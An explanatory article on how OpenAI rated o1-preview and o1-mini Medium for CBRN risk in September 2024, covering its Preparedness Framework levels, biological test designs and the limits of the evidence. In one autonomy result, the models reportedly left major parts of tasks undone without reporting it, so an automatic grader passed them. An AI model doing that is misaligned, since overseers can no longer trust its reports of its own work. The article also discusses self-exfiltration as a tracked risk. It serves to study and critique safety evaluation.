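# OpenAI's September 2024 Medium rating of o1-preview and o1-mini for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

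## The models, the framework and the people who set the rating

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released two language models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It rated both Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, the second of four levels on its own scale. In the system card, a report on safety tests and risk ratings published with the models, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it chose Medium because the models could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. It added that they did not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because the work takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. OpenAI considered the help to experts a limited risk, since they already know a great deal, but said the capability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments".

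The CBRN label covers four kinds of weapon, but almost all the published evidence concerns biological threats. OpenAI focused its testing on them because it believed they had the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk. It also ran a few general biology and chemistry benchmarks for context but left their results out of the card, and it named no radiological or nuclear test.

### The two models

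OpenAI trained both models to reason at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. Before answering, the models write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in which they can try one strategy, notice a mistake and try another. In the release announcement, OpenAI (2024) called this a new level of capability and restarted its numbering at 1 to mark it. On release day, the programmer Willison (2024) cautioned in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the two models were not a simple step up from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, because the better reasoning came with trade-offs in cost and performance.

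OpenAI's o1-preview was an early version of o1, a model the company was still developing. The smaller o1-mini was faster and 80 percent cheaper than o1-preview, and OpenAI recommended it for coding and other work that needs reasoning but not broad knowledge of the world. ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers could use both models from the first day, with weekly limits of 30 messages for o1-preview and 50 for o1-mini. OpenAI raised these limits five days later. Neither model could yet browse the web or accept uploaded files.

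OpenAI's announcement includes a comparison with PhD students on hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology, but that result was for the next update, not the models released that day. OpenAI also updated the web version of the system card on 5 December 2024 for the full o1 (OpenAI, 2024), so the September ratings have to come from the September text.

OpenAI has since placed newer models higher on its scale. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), it treated that product as High in the biological and chemical domain. In its *Safety overview* (2026), it placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, a category in which o1-preview had been Low.

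### The Preparedness Framework

The scale comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's policy for rating and managing catastrophic risks from its models, dated 18 December 2023. The policy defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm to or the death of many people. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, the company was also trying to improve its governance after the board had fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before.

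The framework tracks four categories of risk:

- **Cybersecurity:** the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems.
- **CBRN:** a model's help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.
- **Persuasion:** the power of a model's output to change what people believe or to make them act on it.
- **Model autonomy:** a model's ability to carry out chains of actions by itself, which OpenAI regards as a precondition for a model that copies itself out of the company's control, improves itself or acquires resources.

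A model can be rated Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category, and the level determines whether OpenAI may release the model or continue developing it. Low means roughly that the risk is not yet a significant problem, and Critical means that concern is at its maximum. Each category has its own definition for every level. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels and thresholds speculative and expected to refine them as research came in. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers outside the four categories.

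OpenAI kept the categories separate because a model's abilities need not grow at the same rate in every field. Under the framework, a rise in any single category is enough to trigger the company's commitments. This comes close to the rule that a model's highest category sets its overall rating, but the December 2023 text does not state that rule explicitly. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published a month before the o1 release, states it clearly and attributes it to the framework.

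The results go into a scorecard, a table with one row for each category and separate entries for the risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI intended to update the scorecard frequently. A later revision of the framework, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, turned the scorecard into a set of "Capabilities Reports".

### How OpenAI arrives at a level

The work starts with the Preparedness team, which designs and runs the tests. When the framework came out, Axios reported that the team had four people, including its head, Aleksander Madry, who expected to expand it to between 15 and 20.

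Some of the team's tests are "indicators", whose possible results the team mapped to risk levels in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from across the company, which uses its judgement to set the level. When a score meets a threshold or appears to be nearing one, the group analyses the data further before deciding whether the model has reached that level. For the biological tests, OpenAI published the scores but no cut-off between Low and Medium, so an outsider cannot work out the level from the card alone.

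Under OpenAI's 2023 policy, the group only advises. Its chair decides what the group will recommend and sends the case to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names), which makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the chair and members, in consultation with the board of directors, and can decide without the group's participation. The board is the only check in the process that the chief executive does not appoint. It receives the documents and may reverse a decision or order a different course.

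OpenAI has described the group's role in slightly different ways. It wrote that the group had "recommended" a classification for GPT-4o, but that the group "classified" o1-preview and o1-mini and "determines" the level in each category. The description for the o1 models does not mention a decision by the leadership. The difference probably matters little here, since OpenAI released both models under the group's rating and so at least accepted it. The release announcement mentions board-level review, including by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but does not report what the committee examined or concluded.

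Governments had a smaller role. OpenAI had recently signed agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and gave both early access to a research version of the model. OpenAI presented this as a first step towards a regular process for testing future models. The framework gives such bodies no say in the risk level.

### What the biological tests set out to measure

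OpenAI tested both *pre-mitigation* models, which are research versions without the additional safety training that the launch candidates received, and *post-mitigation* models, which have the safety training needed for launch. It separates the two because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores badly on it even if it could have answered. In one of the September comparisons, OpenAI gave no average scores for the post-mitigation models because they consistently refused at certain stages. Testing the pre-mitigation models gives a better idea of what the system could do if its safeguards failed. For the same reason, the framework calls for tests of the "worst known case", including versions that OpenAI has specially trained for the misuse in question. In September, OpenAI reported using custom training, tailored prompts and supporting software "where relevant" to bring out what the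 models could do.

How much danger a model adds depends partly on what people can already learn from textbooks and search engines. The usual measure is *uplift*, the improvement a person gains from a model over existing resources. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had tried to measure uplift eight months before the o1 rating. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, an earlier model. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse to answer. Graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. The average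 score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The structure of the September tests also comes from that study. OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and set one written task for each. The tasks came from biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a firm that OpenAI chose for its experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. Gryphon also wrote the marking schemes and supplied the first person to grade the answers, a virologist who had spent more than ten years assessing research that could be used for harm. OpenAI kept the tasks and marking schemes private to avoid spreading the information in them. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outside scientists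 cannot check whether the questions were difficult where they needed to be.

OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini with two sets of questions it had made with Gryphon. One set required long written answers across the five stages, which OpenAI graded against detailed marking schemes. The other was a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by doing the work or from those who do. OpenAI wanted the tacit-knowledge questions to be so obscure to outsiders that finding an answer would mean tracking down whoever wrote the relevant paper or knowing the right people. It meant the troubleshooting questions to be too hard for anyone who had not tried the procedure in person.

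Both sets are written tests, but OpenAI's claim about non-experts concerns the *wet lab*, a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials by hand. A model can explain a procedure correctly to someone who then fails to carry it out. In the January study, OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat and that it had not tested whether anyone could physically build one. Testing has since moved closer to lab work, at least in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise that measures how much of a simulated wet-lab workflow with harmless organisms a model can complete on its own.

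### The September scorecard

OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini the same four levels, and it gave the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions the same levels too.

| Category | Level | Ground that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | The models can help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat |
| Persuasion | Medium | The models write arguments about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics |
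| Cybersecurity | Low | The models do not sufficiently advance the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities |
| Model autonomy | Low | The models do not sufficiently advance self-exfiltration, self-improvement or resource acquisition |

The overall rating was Medium, and a Medium rating for either persuasion or CBRN risk would have been enough to produce it. The two category ratings rest on very different kinds of test. The Decoder included both in its headline, *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*.

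To test persuasion, OpenAI took posts from an online forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human raters scored replies by models and forum users from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in total. A reply by the post-mitigation o1-preview had an 81.8 percent chance of rating higher than a randomly chosen human reply, compared with 69.5 percent for o1-mini. OpenAI would have counted a result above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman, and neither model reached it.

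In the cybersecurity tests, the models had to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and recover hidden text. With twelve attempts at each challenge, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7 percent of the high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 2.5 percent at professional level. o1-mini did about as well. The final version of o1-preview solved more, 43.0 percent at high-school level and 7.3 percent at professional level, but OpenAI still judged its cybersecurity risk to be below Medium.

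The models' autonomy results were more mixed than their Low rating suggests. The pre-mitigation o1-preview correctly answered 80.4 percent of 97 multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, compared with 59.8 percent for GPT-4o. But these interviews test work that takes about an hour, and OpenAI gave more weight to longer tasks that represented steps a model might take to gain resources. An automatic grader occasionally passed the models on some of the main tasks, but OpenAI's staff read those attempts and counted them as failures because the models had left major parts undone without reporting it.

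## What the Medium level meant for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Medium for CBRN risk when it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that makes "existing experts" better able to create "a known CBRN threat". OpenAI defined all four levels this way and gave a reason for each threshold.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
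|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information relevant to creating a CBRN threat that is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, because those resources already exist |
| Medium | Gives experts in advanced CBRN-related fields meaningfully better help, which increases their ability to create a known threat. Examples are tacit knowledge, information on specific suppliers and plans for distribution | Users may learn critical information faster than from existing resources, or get more flexible explanations of variations on a step. This makes threats more accessible, but experts already have considerable expertise and reputation, which limits the risk |
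| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field (such as an introductory undergraduate biology course) enough help to create a threat | Even a weak novel threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines are much weaker or do not exist. Access for people with basic training is a major change that requires drastic action, especially for biological and chemical threats, which have less demanding material requirements |
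| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector, or gives anyone at all enough help to create a known threat, or, once connected to tools and equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel threat without human intervention | A novel agent that spreads easily and kills many of those it infects could cause millions of deaths. Access for anyone is the widest access possible. Automation could allow attacks on an unprecedented scale |

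OpenAI did not define "threat vector". The term presumably covers both a harmful agent and a way of delivering it.

### Whom the model helps and what they can make

Most of these definitions combine the person the model helps and the threat that person can then create. The level rises as the person needs less training and as the threat becomes newer and more dangerous.

| Person the model helps | Known threat | Novel threat | Highly dangerous novel threat |
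|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Medium | High | Critical |
| Someone with basic training | High | At least High | At least High |
| Anyone | Critical | Not stated | Not stated |

The two entries are "at least High" because OpenAI wrote "a CBRN threat" for people with basic training, leaving out "known". The gaps in the bottom row probably make no practical difference, because a model that let an untrained person design a novel threat would almost certainly let an expert do so too.

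OpenAI drew the same distinction in its January 2024 study of GPT-4, between "increased access" to information on known threats and "increased novelty", meaning help with new ones. The study tested only access, because language models are best at bringing together what people have already written. OpenAI thought models were unlikely to help with novel threats before they could speed up the search for information on existing ones. If so, a model would normally reach Medium before High, and a Medium rating would serve as an early warning.

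Ratings on this scale depend heavily on whether the threat is new. A model that helps an expert make one of the most dangerous known agents can be rated Medium, while one that enables the same expert to develop an equally dangerous new agent is rated Critical. OpenAI's reason is that defences against new threats are weaker. That is fair for vaccines, but a known agent can also kill a great many people, and the Medium definition doesn't limit how dangerous the known threat may be.

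Automated production, the last route to Critical, does not fit on either line. It depends on what the model can do when connected to laboratory equipment, regardless of the user's expertise. It covers "regulated" threats, so the threat does not have to be new.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the policy as a whole but called the CBRN thresholds "a bit of a mess". He saw little difference between enabling anyone and enabling a student with one introductory course, because with GPT-4 and a digital textbook a few billion people could probably learn the relevant parts of the course in six months. He also doubted that a model able to help a dedicated expert develop a novel threat would be unable to help develop a highly dangerous one. He thought each pair belonged at a single level, either High or Critical, and only automated production seemed to him a clearly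 useful distinction. He reported a biologist's complaint that the proposed evaluations were nonsense and that OpenAI seemed to have written them without any scientist's input, but he thought this too harsh because the document was not yet meant to be a procedure someone could run.

### The wording of the Medium definition

The phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" is the hardest to apply because OpenAI put no number on it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave an example of what Medium would take, a more than twofold time saving on key tasks in an attack. The framework also includes a sample scorecard in which an imaginary model scores Low for CBRN. In the sample, biologists with doctorates write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and a GPT model. The model stays at Low because it brings no improvement in accuracy, completeness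 or innovation. OpenAI sketched the same comparison for undergraduates and extended both to chemical, nuclear and radiological work. It printed the letter X in place of the scores. The sample therefore shows what kind of experiment OpenAI had in mind, but not how large an improvement would raise a model from Low to Medium.

Six weeks later, OpenAI published the results of an experiment of this kind but still could not settle what "meaningful" meant. It treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a reason for greater concern, although in principle only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the step successfully. With GPT-4, more people reached 8 on almost every task, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI warned against relying on that result alone, because standard significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, and in this field missing a real danger may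 be far worse. It also noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, with no correction for multiple comparisons. It concluded that it was still unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the level would probably change with technology. This was consistent with its description of the framework's thresholds as speculative.

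An outsider, thezvi, had the same difficulty applying the definition. When he estimated GPT-4's level in each category, he lacked the information to decide between Low and Medium for CBRN. He suggested replacing the four levels with continuous scores.

"Improved" also needs a baseline. The Low definition uses textbooks and search engines, and OpenAI's reason for the Medium threshold also refers to "existing resources". This is a demanding comparison, because OpenAI had found more dangerous material online than it expected. But the baseline changes over time, as search engines add AI features and older models become existing resources themselves, if they count. In the January study, OpenAI barred the internet-only group from using any generative AI, including search engines' built-in AI features. The December 2023 framework does not specify whether an earlier chatbot counts as an existing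 resource. The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), resolves this by setting the baseline as unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's reason for the Medium threshold includes experts learning critical information faster, which suggests that a model could qualify by saving them time on things they would have found anyway. The definition is stricter, because the help must increase their ability to create a threat. Faster searching does that only if lack of time was one of the things limiting them.

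OpenAI used "existing experts" to mean people already trained in "CBRN-related advanced fields". It did not specify a degree or length of experience. The sample scorecard refers to professionals beyond doctoral level in genetics, virology or microbiology, and the January study used a similar standard. The word "existing" seems to exclude people who gained their expertise from the model. OpenAI cited experts' reputation as a reason why helping them adds only limited risk, probably meaning that they have careers to lose. It dropped the reputation argument in the September system card and kept only the one based on expertise.

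OpenAI did not define "known" either. The word most naturally means an agent or weapon that already exists or that someone has already described. One such threat of any of the four kinds is enough for a Medium rating, so a finding about biology alone can give a model that rating for the whole CBRN category.

### Three hard cases

The definitions mention experts, people with one introductory course, and anyone at all. Many people with relevant skills fall between the first two groups. For example, a technician may have worked for ten years in a plant genetics laboratory but know nothing about dangerous microbes. If a model supplies the missing knowledge and the technician can then create a known threat, this suggests Medium if the technician counts as an expert in a CBRN-related field, but High if the technician counts only as someone with at least basic training. Under the framework, OpenAI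 could not release a model rated High without safeguards that brought the risk back down.

The phrase "anyone with basic training" could include everyone with at least that much training, and therefore the technician. It could also mean that the model must work for people with *only* basic training, in which case success with an experienced technician would not be enough. OpenAI's explanation of why the September models did not enable non-experts does little to resolve the case, because it depends on hands-on laboratory skills, many of which the technician already has.

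A model might help such a person more than it helps a specialist. In the January study, GPT-4 raised the students' scores to the experts' baseline on two of the five tasks. OpenAI drew no strong conclusion from this, partly because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25. Still, the result suggests that the scale may have a gap. Help that brings a half-trained person to expert level may add little to what an expert can already do, so a model could miss both the Medium threshold for experts and the High threshold for beginners.

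A graduate with one laboratory course is an easier case because this is close to OpenAI's example of basic training. If the model enables the graduate to create a threat, the level is High. Partial help is less clear-cut. High requires that people with basic training become able to create a threat, so a graduate who produces a much better plan with the model but then fails in the laboratory does not make the model High. That graduate does not count towards Medium either, because Medium requires only that experts become more able to create a threat. The framework also does not specify how many graduates would have to succeed, how long they could take or whether they could work as a team.

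The last case is an expert who makes a small variation on a known agent. OpenAI mentions "variations on steps" in its reason for the Medium threshold, so a different method of making the same agent suggests Medium. If the change produces something different from the known agent, the level could be High, since OpenAI's reasoning for High extends to weak novel threats. The framework sets no minimum for how different a threat must be to count as novel. A sensible test would be whether existing vaccines and treatments still work, because OpenAI gave weak defences as its reason for treating novel threats more seriously. But OpenAI did not adopt that test, so two careful reviewers could rate the same variation differently.

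OpenAI has since removed several of these boundaries. In its 2025 revision, it dropped Low and Medium, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This removed one level from each pair that thezvi had found hard to separate. High now covers only meaningful help that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Critical covers helping experts develop highly dangerous novel threats, as well as automated production. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about compliance with Californian and European law, the lowest CBRN tier roughly combines the old Low and Medium. It includes both models that offer little more than a search engine and models that give experts "minor uplift". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the main framework is changing again too.

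### Whether help with planning is enough

OpenAI did not repeat the Medium definition when it announced its finding. The definition concerns the ability to create a known threat, and OpenAI found that the models could help experts with the "operational planning" of reproducing one. Reproducing a known threat counts as creating it, but planning is only one part of that process.

On a strict reading, help with planning meets the threshold only if it makes an expert more likely to produce a working threat. OpenAI's September evidence does not show this, since no one in its tests built anything. The January study also gives some reason to doubt that help with planning has this effect. Instructions were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism has been rare, which OpenAI took as a sign that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as microbiology.

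The framework supports a looser reading. Its examples of help that can make a model Medium include "plans for distribution", which is planning for a stage after the threat exists. OpenAI seems to have used "create" for the whole process from idea to release, as it did in its five-stage tests. Its reason for the Medium threshold is also entirely about information and explanation, not success in the lab. Experts, unlike beginners, may already have the practical skills to follow a good plan, so better planning could make a real difference to them.

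The looser reading of the Medium threshold is better, so help with planning alone can meet it if it is meaningfully better than what an expert could get elsewhere. Medium is therefore a fairly modest finding. It does not imply that an expert with o1-preview would succeed, or even that anyone has measured the change in the chance of success.

### The rating as an argument

OpenAI never set out its reasoning for the rating step by step. Put in the framework's terms, the argument would be:

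1. The models give experts meaningfully better help with creating a threat than existing resources do.
2. The threat is a known one.
3. The models do not enable non-experts, including people with basic training, to create a threat.
4. The models do not enable experts to develop a novel threat.
5. The models cannot complete the production of a threat without human intervention.
6. Therefore, the models are Medium.

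The argument is valid because the premises match the definitions of the levels. Premises 1 and 2 show that the models are above Low, and premises 3 to 5 show that they are below High and Critical. If premise 1 is wrong, OpenAI rated the models as riskier than they were, with little effect on safety, but if premise 3 or 4 is wrong, it released a High model as Medium.

Some premises have better support than others. OpenAI supported premise 1 with experts' judgements and graded written answers. It tested premise 5 by giving the models simple laboratory-assistant tasks on a computer, and concluded that they could not yet automate such work. Premise 4 is missing from OpenAI's September summary, though the rating depends on it, and OpenAI described none of its six biological tests as a test of novel threats. The nearest evidence is from January, when participants with GPT-4 scored low for innovation,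 but that was an older model, and OpenAI suspected that people had chosen methods they knew would work. OpenAI expected models to help with known threats first, which makes premise 4 plausible, but a forecast about models in general can't replace testing o1-preview and o1-mini.

Premise 3 is the most disputed. In an October 2024 post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti summarized Medium as advanced knowledge and High as advanced knowledge plus coaching in the wet lab, and argued that OpenAI's test results did not clearly show whether o1-preview was Medium or High. His summary fits OpenAI's reasoning better than it fits the framework, which separates the two levels by the person's training and does not mention coaching. OpenAI's argument from the need for hands-on skills to premise 3 also assumes that non-experts lack those skills. That assumption is reasonable for someone who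 has just finished an introductory course but doubtful for the plant genetics technician.

One known biological threat is enough to establish premises 1 and 2 for the whole CBRN category, but premise 3 must also hold for chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI stated its conclusion about non-experts only for biological threats. Chemical weapons are the most important omission, because the framework identifies chemical and biological weapons as the threats for which wider access would be most worrying.

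## The evidence that the models helped experts plan

To justify the Medium rating, OpenAI needed evidence that o1-preview and o1-mini gave experts meaningfully better help than they could get elsewhere. It relied mainly on three tests. OpenAI graded the models' written answers to questions about creating a biological threat, asked biologists to compare such answers with those of human experts, and let six biologists use o1-preview for a week. All the results it published for the o1 models come from pre-mitigation versions, so safety training did not lower the scores.

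The Medium definition is about what experts can do with a model's help, and experts used one only in the week-long trial. That trial was also the smallest of the three tests and had the least published data.

### Grading the models' answers

The long-form questions cover the five stages that OpenAI used in its January study. For each stage, OpenAI published an average accuracy over 200 trials. Both models did poorly on ideation but well on acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, where they often scored far above GPT-4o. OpenAI called the questions on the last four stages "physical success" questions, presumably because they concern making and using a threat rather than thinking of one.

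This pattern fits the rating, because a model that is weak at ideas but good at explaining the later steps would be more useful to someone who has already chosen a known threat than to someone trying to invent a new one. "Operational planning" is also narrower here than it sounds, because the questions deal with the stages separately and OpenAI did not describe any test in which a model had to write one complete plan.

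OpenAI gave these scores only in a bar chart without numbers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI risks published by the UK government, put the score for release at 15 percent for GPT-4o and 80 percent for o1. It labelled these figures as the share of questions answered correctly. OpenAI's wording suggests one question per stage, marked many times. If so, 80 percent would mean four-fifths of the available marks. Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues cited success rates of 100 and 80 percent in "simulated" mass production and delivery tasks, and cautioned that no details of the tests were available. These are probably the same long-form scores, which would mean that the model only wrote answers and did not simulate the tasks.

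The grader was the pre-mitigation o1-preview itself. OpenAI compared its marks with those of a trusted biosecurity expert and used the expert's feedback to adjust the marking scheme and the grader. Automatic grading was a practical choice, because 200 trials for each of three models at each of five stages would come to 3,000 long answers. If o1-preview has learned something false about a laboratory method, though, it may repeat the error in an answer and then miss it when marking. A detailed marking scheme reduces this risk, but OpenAI did not report how often the grader and the expert agreed, or whether it checked their agreement on answers it had not used to adjust the grader.

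A gain over GPT-4o is also only indirect evidence for a Medium rating, since the definition's baseline is existing resources such as search engines. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN a month earlier, so a much better score is a reason to reassess the level, but it does not show how the new models compare with an expert who has a search engine.

### Comparing the models' answers with experts' answers

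The second test does include such experts. OpenAI recruited 44 biologists with doctorates and collected 5,575 comparisons from them. In each comparison, a biologist saw a model's answer and a human expert's answer to a long-form question and judged which was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. The human answers came from experts who had internet access during the earlier tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI picked each one at random from the three highest-scoring answers.

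The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which evaluators preferred each model's answer.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.5 | 67.4 | 72.4 |
| Understanding | 61.2 | 50.6 | 69.5 |
| Ease of execution in a laboratory | 54.1 | 79.6 | 74.3 |

The pre-mitigation o1-preview beat the expert answers on all three criteria. The smaller o1-mini did best on ease of execution, but its answers were no easier to understand than the experts'. The clearest change from GPT-4o was in accuracy. GPT-4o was roughly level with the experts, while evaluators usually judged the o1 models' answers to be more accurate than the experts'.

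The human answers came from the top three, which made the test harder for the models and strengthens the result. But the experts had probably not spent long on their answers. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Luca Righetti cited an earlier OpenAI post suggesting that such questions took people 25 to 40 minutes. An expert seriously planning an attack could spend months on the same problem.

OpenAI formatted the human answers to control for differences in style, which would have made them harder to tell apart from the models' answers. It did not say whether the evaluators knew which answers came from a model.

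#### How precise the figures are

OpenAI published no margins of error, but a rough one can be calculated. The comparisons covered five models: GPT-4o and the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions of o1-preview and o1-mini. If the comparisons were split equally, each model took part in 1,115. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured in *n* independent judgements is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.724 and *n* = 1,115, this is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval around 72.4 percent runs from about 70 to 75 percent.

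The true uncertainty is larger because the judgements were not independent. On the same assumption, each of the 44 evaluators made about 25 judgements of each model, and one person's judgements tend to go the same way. For example, an evaluator who likes detailed answers will probably prefer the more detailed one nearly every time. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to estimate *ρ*. A value of 0.1 would give a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a value of 0.3 would give about 3.9 points.

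In the most extreme case, if each evaluator always judged the same way, the 1,115 judgements would carry no more information than 44, and the standard error would be about 6.7 points. Even then, 72.4 percent would be more than three standard errors above 50, so the choice of evaluators cannot plausibly explain o1-preview's lead over the expert answers. Smaller leads are less certain, and with *ρ* at only 0.1, chance could explain o1-mini's lead over o1-preview on ease of execution.

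Adding evaluators would not make up for the small number of questions. If OpenAI used one question per stage, as it did in January, the comparison is based on at most five questions and 15 expert answers. A single question that the experts answered badly could move the average by several points.

#### Why a preferred answer is not a successful one

The evaluators read the procedures but did not carry them out, so they could only predict how easy they would be to carry out. A win rate also doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, or whether it was right. An evaluator could prefer the clearer of two answers even if both contained an error that would make the procedure fail.

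Detail can make an answer look better than it is. Outside testers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed. OpenAI acknowledged that this could lead people to rely on information the model had made up. Biologists with doctorates are harder to mislead about biology than most people, but they would still have had to check every detail to be sure an answer was correct.

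The comparison also does not measure uplift, because it compares a model working alone with an expert who has the internet. An expert using the model might correct its mistakes and do better than either alone, or might trust a wrong answer and do worse.

GPT-4o's results differed widely across such measures. Righetti noted that GPT-4o, working alone, seemed to score as low as zero on long-form questions in the September card, although OpenAI had reported in August that novices with GPT-4o's help scored 50 to 70 percent on such questions. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between. The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the biologists' comparisons, in which GPT-4o's answers were about as accurate as the best expert ones. GPT-4o may have scored low because it refused some of the long-form questions. OpenAI said it used a pre-mitigation version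 of GPT-4o in the comparisons but did not specify which version it used for the long-form scores. If refusals lowered those scores, part of the o1 models' apparent gain comes from a difference in safety training rather than better knowledge.

#### How the 72 percent figure changed in retelling

Bengio and colleagues repeated the accuracy figure in January 2025, writing that o1 "produces plans rated superior to plans generated by experts with a PhD" 72 percent of the time. OpenAI's result is narrower. The 72.4 percent measured accuracy alone, for answers to long-form questions rather than complete plans, and came from a research version of o1-preview.

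In the same sentence, they added that o1 provides details that expert evaluators could not find online. This seems to come from the week-long trial, in which two of the six participants said o1-preview had been significantly helpful in providing information they wouldn't have found online. Saying they wouldn't have found it is a weaker claim than saying they could not, and it comes from people who used the model, not from the evaluators who compared answers.

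Bengio and colleagues also wrote that evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of doctoral experts 80 percent of the time, up from 55 percent for GPT-4. The closest figures in the September card are 79.6 percent for o1-mini and 54.1 percent for GPT-4o, while o1-preview scored 74.3 percent. A reader of the review could therefore think that one model had both the best accuracy and the best laboratory instructions. Bengio and colleagues were more careful about what the scores implied, noting that a successful biological attack still takes considerable expertise, materials and skilled physical work.

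### Six experts and a week with o1-preview

For the third test, OpenAI gave six biologists access to the pre-mitigation o1-preview for a week while they answered long-form questions. They could ask the model follow-up questions and challenge its answers, which is much closer to real use than reading a finished answer. All six found that the model helped them significantly beyond what the internet offered.

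In a survey afterwards, all six experts reported that o1-preview had sped up their searches. Two reported that it had helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online, and two that it had helped them organise results and had explained technical procedures in plainer terms. In their comments, they said the model was consistently accurate where they could check it against what they already knew, and that it helped them adapt procedures to new conditions.

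The experts also complained that the model often made up citations and struggled with the details of extremely long procedures, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. OpenAI also found made-up references when it used GPT-4o to screen o1-preview's answers to about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts, along with the reasoning behind them. In 0.38 percent of cases, the screening found false information that the model seemed to have identified as false, mainly when the prompt asked for references the model could not look up. An expert is more likely than a beginner to notice a false reference, but checking it uses up some of the time the model saved.

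The survey does not measure how much better the experts did with the model. In its overview of the tests, OpenAI described this one as comparing how well experts perform "with model assistance vs. without", but it published no scores for either condition and described no control group. OpenAI had run such a comparison with GPT-4 in January, and the same design would have measured the uplift from o1-preview.

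Without such a comparison, the result depends on six people's impressions of a new tool, and people can feel that a tool has helped them even when their work is no better. Six people are also too few to show how common such an experience is. OpenAI did not explain how it chose them, but even if they had been a random sample of biologists, two out of six would be compatible with anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent of biologists getting information they would not have found online.

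Speed was the one benefit all six experts agreed on, and it supports a Medium rating only if lack of time was holding experts back. New information is stronger evidence, but only two reported getting it. OpenAI did not include o1-mini in the trial, so that model's rating rests on the graded answers and the comparisons.

Further evidence from outside testers was mixed. Scientists who assessed o1-preview found it significantly better than existing models at proposing and explaining biological laboratory procedures. But when OpenAI used prompts based on expertise in international security to test help with real-world attacks, o1-preview and o1-mini either refused the most serious prompts or answered them too poorly to give attackers an advantage. This result is weak evidence against the Medium rating, because it combines refusals with inability and OpenAI did not report results for biological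 attacks separately.

The models probably helped experts plan. The graded answers, the comparisons and the week-long trial have different weaknesses, and all three suggest this. None of them measured how much the models helped, so OpenAI was making a judgement when it called the help "meaningful". *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that October, still described the wider evidence on AI and biological weapons as "limited and contested", and warned that laboratory evaluations may miss the complexity of developing a real weapon.

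### Why a biological result set the rating for the whole category

OpenAI rated the whole CBRN category Medium, but the section of the system card that explains the rating is titled "Biological Threat Creation", and all six tests it describes are biological. The only reason OpenAI gave for this focus was the low barriers to entry for biological threats.

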